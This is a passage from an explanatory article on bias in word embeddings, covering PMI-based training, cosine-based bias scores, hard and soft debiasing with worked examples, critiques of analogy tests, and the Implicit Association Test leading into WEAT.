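# Measuring Bias in Word Embeddings: Correcting the Representation or Studying the Text

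## What is a word embedding, and why do people measure bias in one?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word in a computer program. Software computes the numbers from a large collection of texts, called the corpus, by recording which other words tend to occur near that word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. This makes embeddings useful in search engines, sentiment classifiers and other programs that have to treat "doctor" and "physician" as related despite their different spellings.

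The words that appear around a word reflect social habits as well as its meaning. In English text, "nurse" appears in contexts more like those of "she" than those of "he", and the vectors reproduce this difference. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that a popular, freely available embedding contained gender stereotypes, and proposed a method called hard debiasing to remove them. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) proposed tests for measuring such associations, chiefly the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), but no debiasing algorithm. Some people measure bias in order to correct the vectors before an application uses them, while others leave the vectors unchanged and treat them as evidence about the texts and the people who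 wrote them.

### From counts to vectors

Training starts from co-occurrence. Software slides a window along the text, typically a few words to each side of a central word, and notes every pair made of the central word and a neighbour, its "context". Raw counts of these pairs are a poor guide to association, because very common words occur next to everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

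PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / ( #(w) × #(c) ) ]

Here #(w, c) is the number of times word w occurs with context c, #(w) and #(c) are the total counts of w and c, and |D| is the number of pairs in the corpus. For example, in an invented corpus of 10,000 pairs, "nurse" is the central word in 100.

| Context word | Pairs with this context | Expected with "nurse" by chance | Observed with "nurse" | PMI (natural log) |
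|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 400 | 4 | 12 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| he | 1,200 | 12 | 12 | log 1 = 0 |
| engine | 200 | 2 | 1 | log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 |

"Nurse" occurs twelve times with "she" and twelve times with "he". But "he" is three times as common in this corpus, so its co-occurrences with "nurse" are about what chance would produce, while "she" occurs with "nurse" three times as often as chance would predict. A pair that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity, which is awkward to compute with, so researchers often set all negative values to zero. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, offer an intuition for why this does little harm: people easily associate "Canada" with "snow", but they hardly ever think of "Canada" and "desert" as words that don't go together.

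One could represent "nurse" by its entire row of PMI values, one for each possible context. In the English Wikipedia corpus that Levy and Goldberg used, 189,533 words were frequent enough to keep, so each row would have that many entries. An embedding compresses the row into roughly 100 to 300 numbers.

Skip-gram, one of the algorithms in the word2vec software package, compresses the table without ever building it. It starts by giving each word and each context a random vector, then goes through the text. For every pair that occurs, it adjusts the two vectors to increase their dot product (multiply the entries position by position, then add up). It also draws k contexts at random for each such pair and adjusts the vectors to decrease those dot products. Levy and Goldberg proved that with enough dimensions, the best possible result has every dot product equal to PMI(w, c) − log k. Skip-gram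 therefore implicitly factorises a shifted PMI matrix, which means it finds two thin tables of vectors whose product is the big table of PMI values minus a constant. The constant is the same for every pair, so subtracting it doesn't change the gap of 1.10 between "she" and "he" in the example. With only a few hundred dimensions, the product is approximate, and the training objective penalises errors on rare pairs less than errors on frequent ones.

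GloVe, the other common algorithm, collects all the co-occurrence counts in one pass and then fits the vectors to them, which implicitly factorises a matrix of log counts. It also fits an extra constant for each word and each context. Those constants can account for how common the words are, and when they do, the vectors again represent something close to PMI.

Both algorithms produce static embeddings, in which each word has one vector regardless of context. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the vector for "man" therefore blends the noun with the exclamation "oh man!" and the verb in "man the station". Language models compute contextual embeddings, which give a word a different vector in each sentence.

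### Comparing two words, or two groups of words

The usual measure of how related two words are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so the cosine depends only on their directions. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and have a cosine of 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

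PMI describes how often two words appear together, whereas the cosine similarity between their vectors describes how similar their contexts are. Two words can therefore have a high cosine without ever appearing together. (The field assumes that similar contexts lead to similar vectors; Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that skip-gram guarantees it.) The difference matters for gender because writers tend to mention it when it is unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting those phrases alone would suggest that nurses are more often male than quarterbacks are. The vector for "nurse" is nonetheless closer to "female" than to "male", because it also reflects the other words that appear around "nurse". But no one can trace a cosine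 back to particular sentences, and a high cosine between "nurse" and "she" does not estimate how often a corpus mentions female nurses.

A single word is also an unreliable measure of a concept, so researchers represent each concept with a set of seed words. For "female", Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten: "she", "her", "woman", "Mary", "herself", "daughter", "mother", "gal", "girl" and "female". Every bias measure of this family needs such lists. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, gathered 178 of them from 18 highly cited papers and traced where they came from. Some researchers borrowed lists from psychology, as Caliskan and colleagues did with the word lists of the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair concepts. Others took names and occupations from the US census and labour statistics, paid crowd workers to supply words, or picked words after reading the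 corpus. Seven of the 18 papers reused seeds from earlier bias research. A seed list can itself contain the bias it is meant to detect. One published set for "domestic work" includes "mom" and "mum", so any test of whether domestic work is associated with women has part of its answer built in. Antoniak and Mimno found that the choice of seeds can change a study's conclusion.

### What "bias" means

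In machine learning, "bias" meant prior information, with no implication of prejudice, long before anyone worried about sexism in word embeddings. Caliskan and colleagues start from this neutral meaning, calling bias "a necessary prerequisite for intelligent action". In their first test, flower names lie closer to pleasant words than insect names do, which is a bias of this kind that nobody wants to correct.

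Some associations also match the world. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by how strongly their vectors lean female, compared the scores with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. They call such associations "veridical". An embedding without them would be a worse guide to the American labour market. The correlation means only that the scores and percentages rise together closely, so a word's score can't be read as the percentage of women in that occupation.

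Bias can also mean harm. Caliskan and colleagues use "stereotyped" only for prior information that comes from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and "prejudiced" only for actions based on that information. *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry by Birhane (2026), defines the term as discriminatory, unjust or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes of systems. Read strictly, that definition does not cover a stored set of word vectors until someone uses them.

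One association can fit all of these descriptions at once. The link between "nurse" and "she" is prior information, it agrees with employment figures, and it becomes a harmful stereotype when a hiring program marks down a man who applies for a nursing job. Inspecting the vectors will not settle which description applies. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* offers a more useful, neutral definition of bias as "deviation from a standard", which may be statistical, moral or legal. Under this definition, anyone who reports a bias needs to state the standard.

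Bolukbasi and colleagues hold that words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", should be equally distant from "man" and "woman". They accept that "nurse" is close to "woman", since it is somewhat close to "man" too, but take a difference between the two distances to suggest bias. They exempt words like "brother", which ought to be nearer to "man" because gender is part of its definition. They concede that the choice of words is subjective and should ideally suit the application. The comparison with employment figures implies a different standard, and a perfectly neutral "nurse" would deviate from it. Antoniak and Mimno blame a lack of precise definitions for many of the errors they found in the literature. Without such definitions, two people could report the same score and mean opposite things by it.

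### Correcting models and studying texts

In the same paper, Antoniak and Mimno call the two uses downstream and upstream, picturing a current that runs from texts through embeddings to applications. In the downstream use, researchers measure bias to reduce it and to check that they have, because harmful associations in a model may spread into practical systems such as those that serve job advertisements. In the upstream use, social scientists and scholars in the digital humanities measure bias to compare corpora "of social, political, or literary interest" and to draw conclusions about their authors.

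To illustrate how a biased embedding could affect an application, Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a web search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University. The department's directory has 127 student pages that are nearly identical except for the names. An embedding can improve the search by linking "PhD student" to "graduate research assistant". But if the vectors for computing terms also lie closer to male names, the search engine will rank John's page above Mary's just because of their names. Where the vectors came from hardly matters to whoever runs the search engine. Bolukbasi and colleagues found stereotypes in an embedding trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, and Antoniak and Mimno could find no comprehensive description of that collection.

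*Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2018) distinguishes a "downstream-centered" approach from a "corpus-centered" one. In the corpus-centred approach, they wrote, researchers use embeddings as if they were simulating a survey that asks the people who wrote a corpus to free-associate. A talk on the paper opened with the word "marijuana" in three corpora: the sports pages of the New York Times, a science forum on Reddit, and the opinions of a US appeals court. In the sports pages, Antoniak and Mimno found "testing", "steroid" and "suspensions" among its nearest neighbours, which fits the reasons a sports reporter would mention the drug. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) also distinguishes between using embeddings to analyse language and using them to perform tasks.

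Corpora for this kind of work are small and have to stay small. One collection in *Bad Seeds* holds 8,888 New York Times articles from eleven weeks of 2016, about 7.2 million words, or less than a ten-thousandth of the Google News corpus. A researcher studying those weeks cannot add articles from other weeks, and one studying eighteenth-century books is limited to the books written then. Static embeddings also remained in use in upstream research after language models arrived because the corpora are so small. In 2021 Antoniak and Mimno still considered static vectors trained on the collection itself the best choice, because training a contextual model takes far more text than such a collection contains, and a pretrained one may bring in associations from other text.

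| | Downstream use | Upstream use |
|---|---|---|
| Object judged | The embedding, as a component of an application | The corpus, and through it the authors and their society |
| Typical corpus | Large and generic; its source matters little | Small and special-purpose; its source is the point |
| Comparison made | The same embedding before and after correction, or against a standard such as equal distance | One corpus against another: periods, genres, newspapers, communities |
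| What counts as an error | A harmful association that the measure misses, or a correction that destroys useful meaning | A score that comes from the seed words, the training settings or chance instead of the text |
| What people do with the result | Change the vectors, or decide whether they are fit for the application | Report it as a finding |

The founding papers belong partly in both columns. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote mainly for the downstream use, but also suggested that embeddings could extract implicit gender associations from a large body of text. Caliskan and colleagues offered tests but no way to debias. They warned about prejudiced résumé screening and hoped that the WEAT might, after further testing, reveal the associations of historic populations, whom psychologists cannot examine. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) mention both motives in the introduction to *Considerations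 for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, then caution that a bias score may depend more on how the embedding was trained than on the corpus.

### One number, two verdicts

Suppose that in some embedding the cosine between "nurse" and "she" is 0.40 and the cosine between "nurse" and "he" is 0.25, a difference of 0.15. These figures are invented, but the direction is realistic. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in the Google News embedding, "nurse" leans more towards "she" than any other occupation except "homemaker".

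An engineer who builds a tool to sort job applications has reason to treat the 0.15 difference as a defect, because an applicant's sex should not affect the ranking and the embedding could let it. Bolukbasi and colleagues aim to make "nurse" equidistant from "he" and "she", which would reduce the difference to zero. They acknowledge that a gendered association might capture useful statistics in some applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality because software might amplify stereotypes.

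A historian might get the same 0.15 from an embedding trained on newspapers from the 1950s, and 0.05 from one trained on the same newspapers half a century later. The difference is the finding, provided it holds up with other seed words and repeated training. Correcting the vectors first would ruin the study, because "nurse" would score zero in both periods and the newspapers would appear not to have changed. Antoniak and Mimno wrote in 2018 that, for this kind of research, implicit bias is "not a problem that must be fixed but rather a means of measurement".

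Research on language models often uses "upstream" in another sense, to refer to pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from general text before developers fine-tune it for a task. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed et al., 2022) uses "upstream mitigation" to mean reducing bias in a model before fine-tuning, in the hope that the finished classifier will discriminate less. In Antoniak and Mimno's terms, that purpose is downstream, because the goal is to improve an application's behavior rather than to learn about the people who wrote the training text.

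## How does hard debiasing find and remove a gender direction?

Hard debiasing alters an embedding after training, so it doesn't require access to the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues first estimate the gender direction, the line in the vector space along which paired words such as "she" and "he" differ most consistently. They then decide which words should keep their component along that line because gender is part of their meaning, and remove that component from every other word. They wanted to make words such as "nurse" neutral while keeping "father" close to "man" and preserving the relationships among words about football or fashion.

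Their main test case was the Google News embedding, which has 300 dimensions and covers 3 million words and phrases. They scaled every vector to length 1, so the dot product of two words equals their cosine similarity. For most experiments, they kept only the 26,377 of the 50,000 most frequent entries that were short and had no capital letters, digits or punctuation.

### Ten pairs, one direction

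The simplest gender direction is the difference between two vectors, she − he. But different gendered pairs give different directions; grandmother − grandfather, for example, is not parallel to gal − guy. The directions differ because some words have unrelated meanings (legislators "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one), each pair has its own associations, and a finite corpus adds noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, matching each of their ten female seed words with a male counterpart, such as "she" with "he", "gal" with "guy" and "Mary" with "John".

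For each pair they compute the midpoint of the two vectors and subtract it from both, which leaves two arrows of equal length pointing in opposite directions. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the twenty arrows spread out most. If Dᵢ is the i-th pair and μᵢ its midpoint, the gender direction g is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

C = Σᵢ Σ_{w in Dᵢ} (w − μᵢ)(w − μᵢ)ᵀ / 2

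In the Google News vectors, this one direction accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same analysis on sets of ten random vectors, the variance decreased gradually from one component to the next.

They also asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and by stereotype, such as "sewing". For the 100 most frequent suggestions of each kind, they checked whether the word lay closer to the female or the male member of each pair. The pair she–he sorted 92% of the definitional words correctly and 89% of the stereotyped ones. Because distance from "she" and "he" reflects stereotypes almost as well as definitions, the gender direction doesn't separate the two, and the method needs a list of words to do so.

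The method also assumes that gender lies along a straight line or in a flat subspace. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) point out that there is no prior reason to expect this of a complex social phenomenon. They built nonlinear versions of the method, using five functions that map the vectors into a higher-dimensional space, and found that these did no better than the original on several bias tests. That is a good reason to keep the simpler method, though both versions could leave the same traces of gender behind.

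### Direct bias

Once g is known, the position of any word along it is a single cosine. Bolukbasi and colleagues define the direct bias of an embedding as an average over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ_{w in N} |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strictly the formula measures bias. With c = 1, the formula averages the absolute values of the cosines, ignoring whether words lean female or male. With c = 0, any word with a nonzero component along g counts as 1, which might suit college admissions, where even a small preference would be unacceptable.

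For 327 occupation words and c = 1, the direct bias of the Google News embedding was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. But a random direction in 300 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with any given word, so 0.08 is less than twice the value expected by chance. The average also doesn't show the extremes, such as "homemaker" at the female end and "maestro" at the male end. And since Mirzaev and colleagues found that direct bias shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, researchers can't use it to rank embeddings with different numbers of dimensions.

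Direct bias can also be entirely wrong, as Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved with a small example in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*. Two female words are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male partners are at (1, −2) and (1, 2), so the female words are both on the left and the male words both on the right. Within each pair, however, the vertical gap is larger than the horizontal one, so principal component analysis picks the vertical axis as g, even though the two vertical gaps run in opposite directions. A word at (0, 1) is on average no closer to the female words than to the male ones, yet its direct bias is 1, the maximum. A word at (1, 0) is closer to both male words than to either female word, yet its direct bias is 0.

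Schröder and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in BERT, an early language model, where two unusual pairs out of 25 largely determined the principal component. The ten pairs in the Google News embedding are more closely aligned. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) calculated that the differences between the two words in each pair have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, against 0.00 for differences between randomly chosen words. The ten differences point in broadly the same direction, although a word's score can still change with the pair a researcher picks.

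### Indirect bias: softball and football

Suppose someone deleted "she", "he" and all other gendered words from the embedding. The direct bias would have nothing left to refer to, but "receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because writers associate both "receptionist" and "softball" with women. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias. To measure it, they split each vector into its part along the gender direction and the remainder, w = w_g + w_⊥, and ask how much of the similarity between two words disappears with the gender part:

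β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w_⊥ · v_⊥) / (‖w_⊥‖ ‖v_⊥‖) ] / (w · v)

In an invented three-dimensional example, the first axis is the gender direction, nurse is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and receptionist is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Their cosine is 0.744. Removing the first coordinate and rescaling both vectors to length 1 lowers it to 0.6, so β = (0.744 − 0.6) / 0.744, or about 19%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to the occupations at the two ends of the line from "softball" to "football". Each percentage is the value of β between an occupation and the sport at its end of the line.

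| End of the line | Most extreme occupations before debiasing | Most extreme occupations after hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| softball | pitcher (−1%), bookkeeper (20%), receptionist (67%), registered nurse (29%), waitress (35%) | pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper, investigator |
| football | footballer (2%), businessman (31%), pundit (10%), maestro (42%), cleric (2%) | footballer, cleric, vice chancellor, lecturer, midfielder |

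"Pitcher" is close to "softball" because softball teams have pitchers, and removing gender barely changes that similarity, but it removes two thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". "Bookkeeper" stays near "softball" even after debiasing. Because β is a share of the original cosine, a large percentage can describe a small change if the two words were not very similar. Bolukbasi and colleagues also had no independent measure of how much of such a similarity is due to gender, so they present the case as a promising illustration.

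### Which words to leave alone

Gender-specific words are much rarer than neutral ones, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gender-specific words to exempt from debiasing and treated the rest as neutral. They searched dictionary definitions of the 26,377 entries for terms such as "female", "man" or "daughter", then checked the hits by hand, because a word like "mating" can have "female" in its definition but apply to both sexes. They had web search in mind and classed doubtful cases, such as items of clothing, as neutral. This left 218 words. Most are obvious ("he", "sister", "congressman"), but the list also includes "feminism", "handyman", "diva", "viagra" and "deer".

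To cover all 3 million entries, they trained a linear support vector machine, which fits a flat boundary between two groups of labelled vectors. One group was the 218 gender-specific words, and the other was the rest of the smaller vocabulary. They then ran the classifier on every entry outside that vocabulary and added those it labelled gender-specific, for a total of 6,449.

The classifier was right in well over 99% of cases in cross-validation, but so few words are gender-specific that a program labelling every word neutral would do about as well. With both groups weighted equally, its accuracy was 95%. Its F-score, which combines the share of flagged words that were gender-specific with the share of gender-specific words it found, was only 0.63. Neutral words that it flags by mistake keep their stereotypes, while debiasing removes part of the meaning of any gendered word it misses. The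 list that Bolukbasi and colleagues released with their code has 1,441 words instead of the paper's 6,449, so people who use that file exempt a different set of words from debiasing.

### Neutralise and equalize

Hard debiasing changes the vectors in two steps. The first, neutralise, subtracts from every neutral word its part along the gender direction and rescales the result to length 1:

w ← (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖

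The second step, equalize, applies to pairs such as she–he or grandmother–grandfather. It gives both words the same vector apart from gender, and places them at equal distances on opposite sides of zero along the gender direction. For a pair with midpoint μ, let ν = μ − μ_g be the midpoint without its gender part. Each word of the pair becomes

w ← ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖

The square root gives the new vector a length of 1.

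This three-dimensional example shows both steps, again with the gender direction g as the first axis. Let she = (0.8, 0.6, 0), he = (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The difference between "she" and "he" is not parallel to g, which is normal for a single pair when g is computed from ten pairs. Neutralising removes the 0.6 from "nurse" and leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which rescales to (0, 1, 0).

Equalizing "she" and "he" starts with their midpoint, μ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4). Removing its gender component gives ν = (0, 0.3, 0.4), whose squared length is 0.25. The new gender components each have size √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.866. "She" lies 0.7 above the midpoint on the gender axis and "he" 0.7 below, so "she" becomes (0.866, 0.3, 0.4) and "he" becomes (−0.866, 0.3, 0.4).

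| | she | he | nurse | Similarity of nurse to she | Similarity of nurse to he |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | −0.36 |
| After neutralising | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| After equalizing | (0.866, 0.3, 0.4) | (−0.866, 0.3, 0.4) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The middle row shows why neutralizing is not enough. "Nurse" no longer has any component along the gender direction, but it is still closer to "she" than to "he" because those two words also differ on the other two axes. After equalizing, they differ only along the gender direction, where "nurse" is zero. By the same argument, every neutral word is guaranteed to be equally distant from both words in every equalized pair.

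Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate equalizing with the word "babysit", which starts out much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". Equalizing makes it equally close to both. "Babysit" can still be closer to the grandparent words than to "gal" and "guy", since that is a difference of age rather than gender.

Subtracting the midpoint along the gender direction matters because in some pairs both words lie on the same side of zero. In the Google News vectors, both "female" and "male" lie on the female side, perhaps because of phrases such as "male nurse". Without the subtraction, the two words would end up with the same vector.

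Equalizing also discards some useful information. A program that predicts text should rate "to grandfather a regulation" as more likely than "to grandmother a regulation", but equalizing removes that distinction from the vectors.

### The soft alternative

For applications that need such distinctions, Bolukbasi and colleagues offer soft debiasing. It applies one linear transformation T to all the vectors, chosen to minimise

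‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W contains all the word vectors, N contains the vectors of the neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The first term penalises changes in the dot products between words, and the second penalises any remaining overlap between the neutral words and the gender direction. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2. If λ is very large, the transformation removes the gender component from the neutral words completely, as neutralising does.

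*Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which appeared a month before the main paper, used an early form of this method. It used the single direction he − she and fitted the transformation to 350 words that crowd workers had suggested as stereotyped. When tested on 88 other suggested words, the transformation reduced their variance along the gender direction from 0.02 to 0.001, while the variance of randomly chosen background words barely changed, from 0.005 to 0.0055. The correction therefore carried over to stereotyped words outside the training set. In the main paper, however, soft debiasing removed fewer stereotyped analogies than hard debiasing.

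### The evaluation

Before correcting anything, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the geometry matches what people regard as stereotypes. Ten American crowd workers judged each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between these judgements and the occupations' positions along the she − he direction was 0.51. This agreement is moderate, and the phrase "closely aligned" in the paper's introduction overstates it.

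To test the correction, they wrote a program that generates analogies. It scores every pair of words x and y by how nearly their difference runs parallel to she − he:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The limit on distance keeps the two words related; for vectors of length 1, it requires a cosine of at least 0.5. Ten workers rated each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. Before debiasing, most workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs (19%), among them midwife–doctor and sewing–carpentry. After hard debiasing, that number fell to 9 (6%), while the number of appropriate pairs such as queen–king stayed about the same.

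The drop from 19% to 6% confirms only that the algorithm does what its algebra guarantees. After equalizing, she − he lies exactly along the gender direction, and the difference between two neutralised words has no component in that direction, so any pair of neutralised words scores zero. Sewing–carpentry therefore cannot return to the list, no matter how many stereotypes survive elsewhere in the vectors. The 9 remaining pairs, which include hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper, all contain a word from the hand-made list of 218 exemptions. It would take a different test to find out whether someone could still recover gender from the corrected vectors by other means.

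The evidence that hard debiasing preserves the rest of the embedding is stronger, because the algebra doesn't determine the benchmark scores in advance. Two of the three benchmarks measure whether related words have similar vectors, and the third uses ordinary analogy puzzles.

| Benchmark (smaller vocabulary) | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, Rubenstein and Goodenough | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
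| Word similarity, WordSim | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogy puzzles | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

The full embedding gave similarly stable results. The method removes one direction out of 300. Occupation words have an average cosine of 0.08 with that direction, and a word with that cosine loses less than 1% of its squared length.

### The dispute over analogies

The paper's title comes from a different kind of program, an analogy solver. Given "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ?", a solver computes programmer − man + woman and returns the word whose vector is nearest to the result, in this case "homemaker". But standard solvers exclude the words in the question from their answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that "computer programmer" was therefore never a possible answer. When they lifted the restriction, the solver returned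 "computer programmer", and its answer to "he is to doctor as she is to ?" changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

Lifting the restriction does not make the test fair either. When Nissim and colleagues lifted it on a standard set of analogy puzzles, the solver's accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because it now repeated a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". Such a solver would probably also answer "doctor" to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", whether or not the embedding was biased. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but argue that analogies are a poor way to find them.

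Zhang and colleagues object to the title analogy for another reason. The vectors for "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, so subtracting one and adding the other changes little, and the solver returns a word close to the one it was given. "Homemaker" and "computer programmer" have a cosine of 0.50, which is high for this embedding, and they attribute this to noise. When they gave the solver "man is to apple as woman is to ?", it returned "apples", which has nothing to do with gender.

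These criticisms undermine the paper's title, the similar examples in its introduction, and one example from its evaluation. In the evaluation example, Bolukbasi and colleagues report that debiasing changes the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to ?" from "nurse" to "physician". The restriction ruled out the natural answer, "doctor". The criticisms do not affect the correlation of 0.51, the direct bias of 0.08 or the softball example, because none of these involve analogies.

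The 150 rated pairs came from the pair generator, not from a solver. Bolukbasi and colleagues named it as a weakness of solvers that the nearest word is often the one in the question. When they used the solver's arithmetic to produce whole pairs, they got petite–diminutive and east–west, which have little to do with gender, whereas their generator gave petite–lanky and nurse–surgeon. The generator can't return doctor–doctor, because two identical vectors have no difference to compare. But it ranks all the pairs in the vocabulary instead of being asked for the female counterpart of a doctor, and other people then judge the results. Nissim and colleagues agree that this leaves much less room for subjective choices.

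Zhang and colleagues extend their objection to the generator, arguing that it merely returns pairs of similar words. However, they say it requires a distance of exactly 1, when the original paper allows any distance up to 1. Word pairs must be similar to qualify, but their ranking depends on the direction of the difference between their vectors, so apple–apples would qualify without scoring highly.

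A better-founded worry is that the generator's output depends on its settings. Nissim and colleagues used its formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" with different vocabulary sizes and distance limits. With the paper's limit of 1 and the 50,000 most frequent words, the answer was "midwife". Lowering the limit to 0.8 gave "doctors", and expanding the vocabulary to 100,000 words gave "gynecologist", which ranks just outside the original cut-off. "Computer programmer" also falls outside it, so the title analogy could not have been among the 150 pairs. The 19% figure therefore depends on settings that have no correct value. In the workshop paper, which used 1,000 pairs, 21% of the workers' judgements were "stereotypical", which suggests that the share is not specific to one list. Another 32% were "nonsensical".

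### Correcting society, or studying it

Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipate the objection that an embedding merely reflects society, so one should debias society instead. They reply that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, that less biased systems could help "in a small way" to reduce bias in society, and that machine learning should at the very least not amplify it. This reply depends on whether applications pass on or amplify the bias in their embeddings. They support the claim that applications do this with the imagined search for a PhD student, but they did not measure any application. In the workshop version, they acknowledged that they did not know whether any mainstream search engine used embeddings.

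Bolukbasi et al. suggest that embeddings could be used to extract gender associations from a body of text, which would require the uncorrected vectors. They compare this use to the Implicit Association Test, which often detects associations that people do not report about themselves. They also placed the same occupations along she − he in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, and found a rank correlation of 0.81 with Google News. They concluded that the stereotypes are not an artefact of one corpus or one algorithm. This finding is useful for correcting embeddings in general, but it makes embeddings look less suited to showing what is distinctive about a particular corpus, because two very different collections produced similar rankings.

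Removing gender can also serve as a research tool. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, had independently used it this way a few months earlier, on an embedding trained on about 14 million student reviews of professors. Schmidt subtracted two directions, he − she and man − woman, from every word, including the pronouns themselves, to see what the reviews would look like without gender. In the original vectors, the nearest neighbours of "she" included "lady", "bubbly", "ditzy" and "teacher". In the altered ones, they included "he", "guy" and "professor". Schmidt concluded that students use the title "professor" more readily for men. This finding depends on comparing the two sets of vectors.

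## How do the association tests of Caliskan and colleagues work, and what did they find?

Hard debiasing requires expressing a bias as a direction in the vector space, and Caliskan and colleagues doubt that this is possible for every kind of bias. Their tests need only cosine similarities between groups of words, so the tests work for flowers and insects, or for African-American and European-American names, as well as for gender. Caliskan and colleagues adapted the design from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use on people. They wanted to demonstrate bias and did not propose an algorithm for removing it.

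### The Implicit Association Test

Anthony Greenwald and two other psychologists introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. Participants sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys as fast as they can. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key while insects and unpleasant words share the other, so "rose" and "happiness" require the same key. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists take this as a sign that they associate pleasantness more closely with flowers than with insects.

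To express the difference for a whole group of participants, researchers compute an effect size. Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, give it as

d = (M_incompatible − M_compatible) / SD

where each M is the average response time in one round, on a logarithmic scale, and SD is the average of the standard deviations in the two rounds. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Greenwald's 32 participants had an effect size of 1.35 for flowers and insects.

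Bryson (2017), in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, objects that the common summary of this result, "people find flowers more pleasant than insects", isn't entirely correct. The test compares one complete pairing with the opposite one, so no one can separate out the part about flowers.

Psychologists still argue about what the IAT measures. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, found no evidence that it measures anything implicit, such as a hidden racial bias, or that it usefully improves predictions of behaviour. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, analysed six datasets in which 2,036 people took the race IAT twice. Their estimates of people's evaluative associations were not very stable between the two tests. The review *Eliminating Explicit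 and Implicit Biases in Health Care* reports that Greenwald and colleagues, who defend the test, found in a meta-analysis that IAT scores predict behaviour, and argue that statistically small effects can have large social effects. But the review also advises against using the test to label individuals as racist or sexist.

Much of this dispute is about individuals' scores. Caliskan and colleagues compared their results with group averages, which can be stable even when each person's score is noisy. They also suggested that finding the same associations in text makes the IAT more credible. It does so only in part, because text can show that an association is common in a culture's language but not that a person's reaction times reveal their hidden attitudes.

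### From reaction times to cosines

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. It needs two equally long lists of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w receives a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean_{a in A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b in B} cos(w, b)

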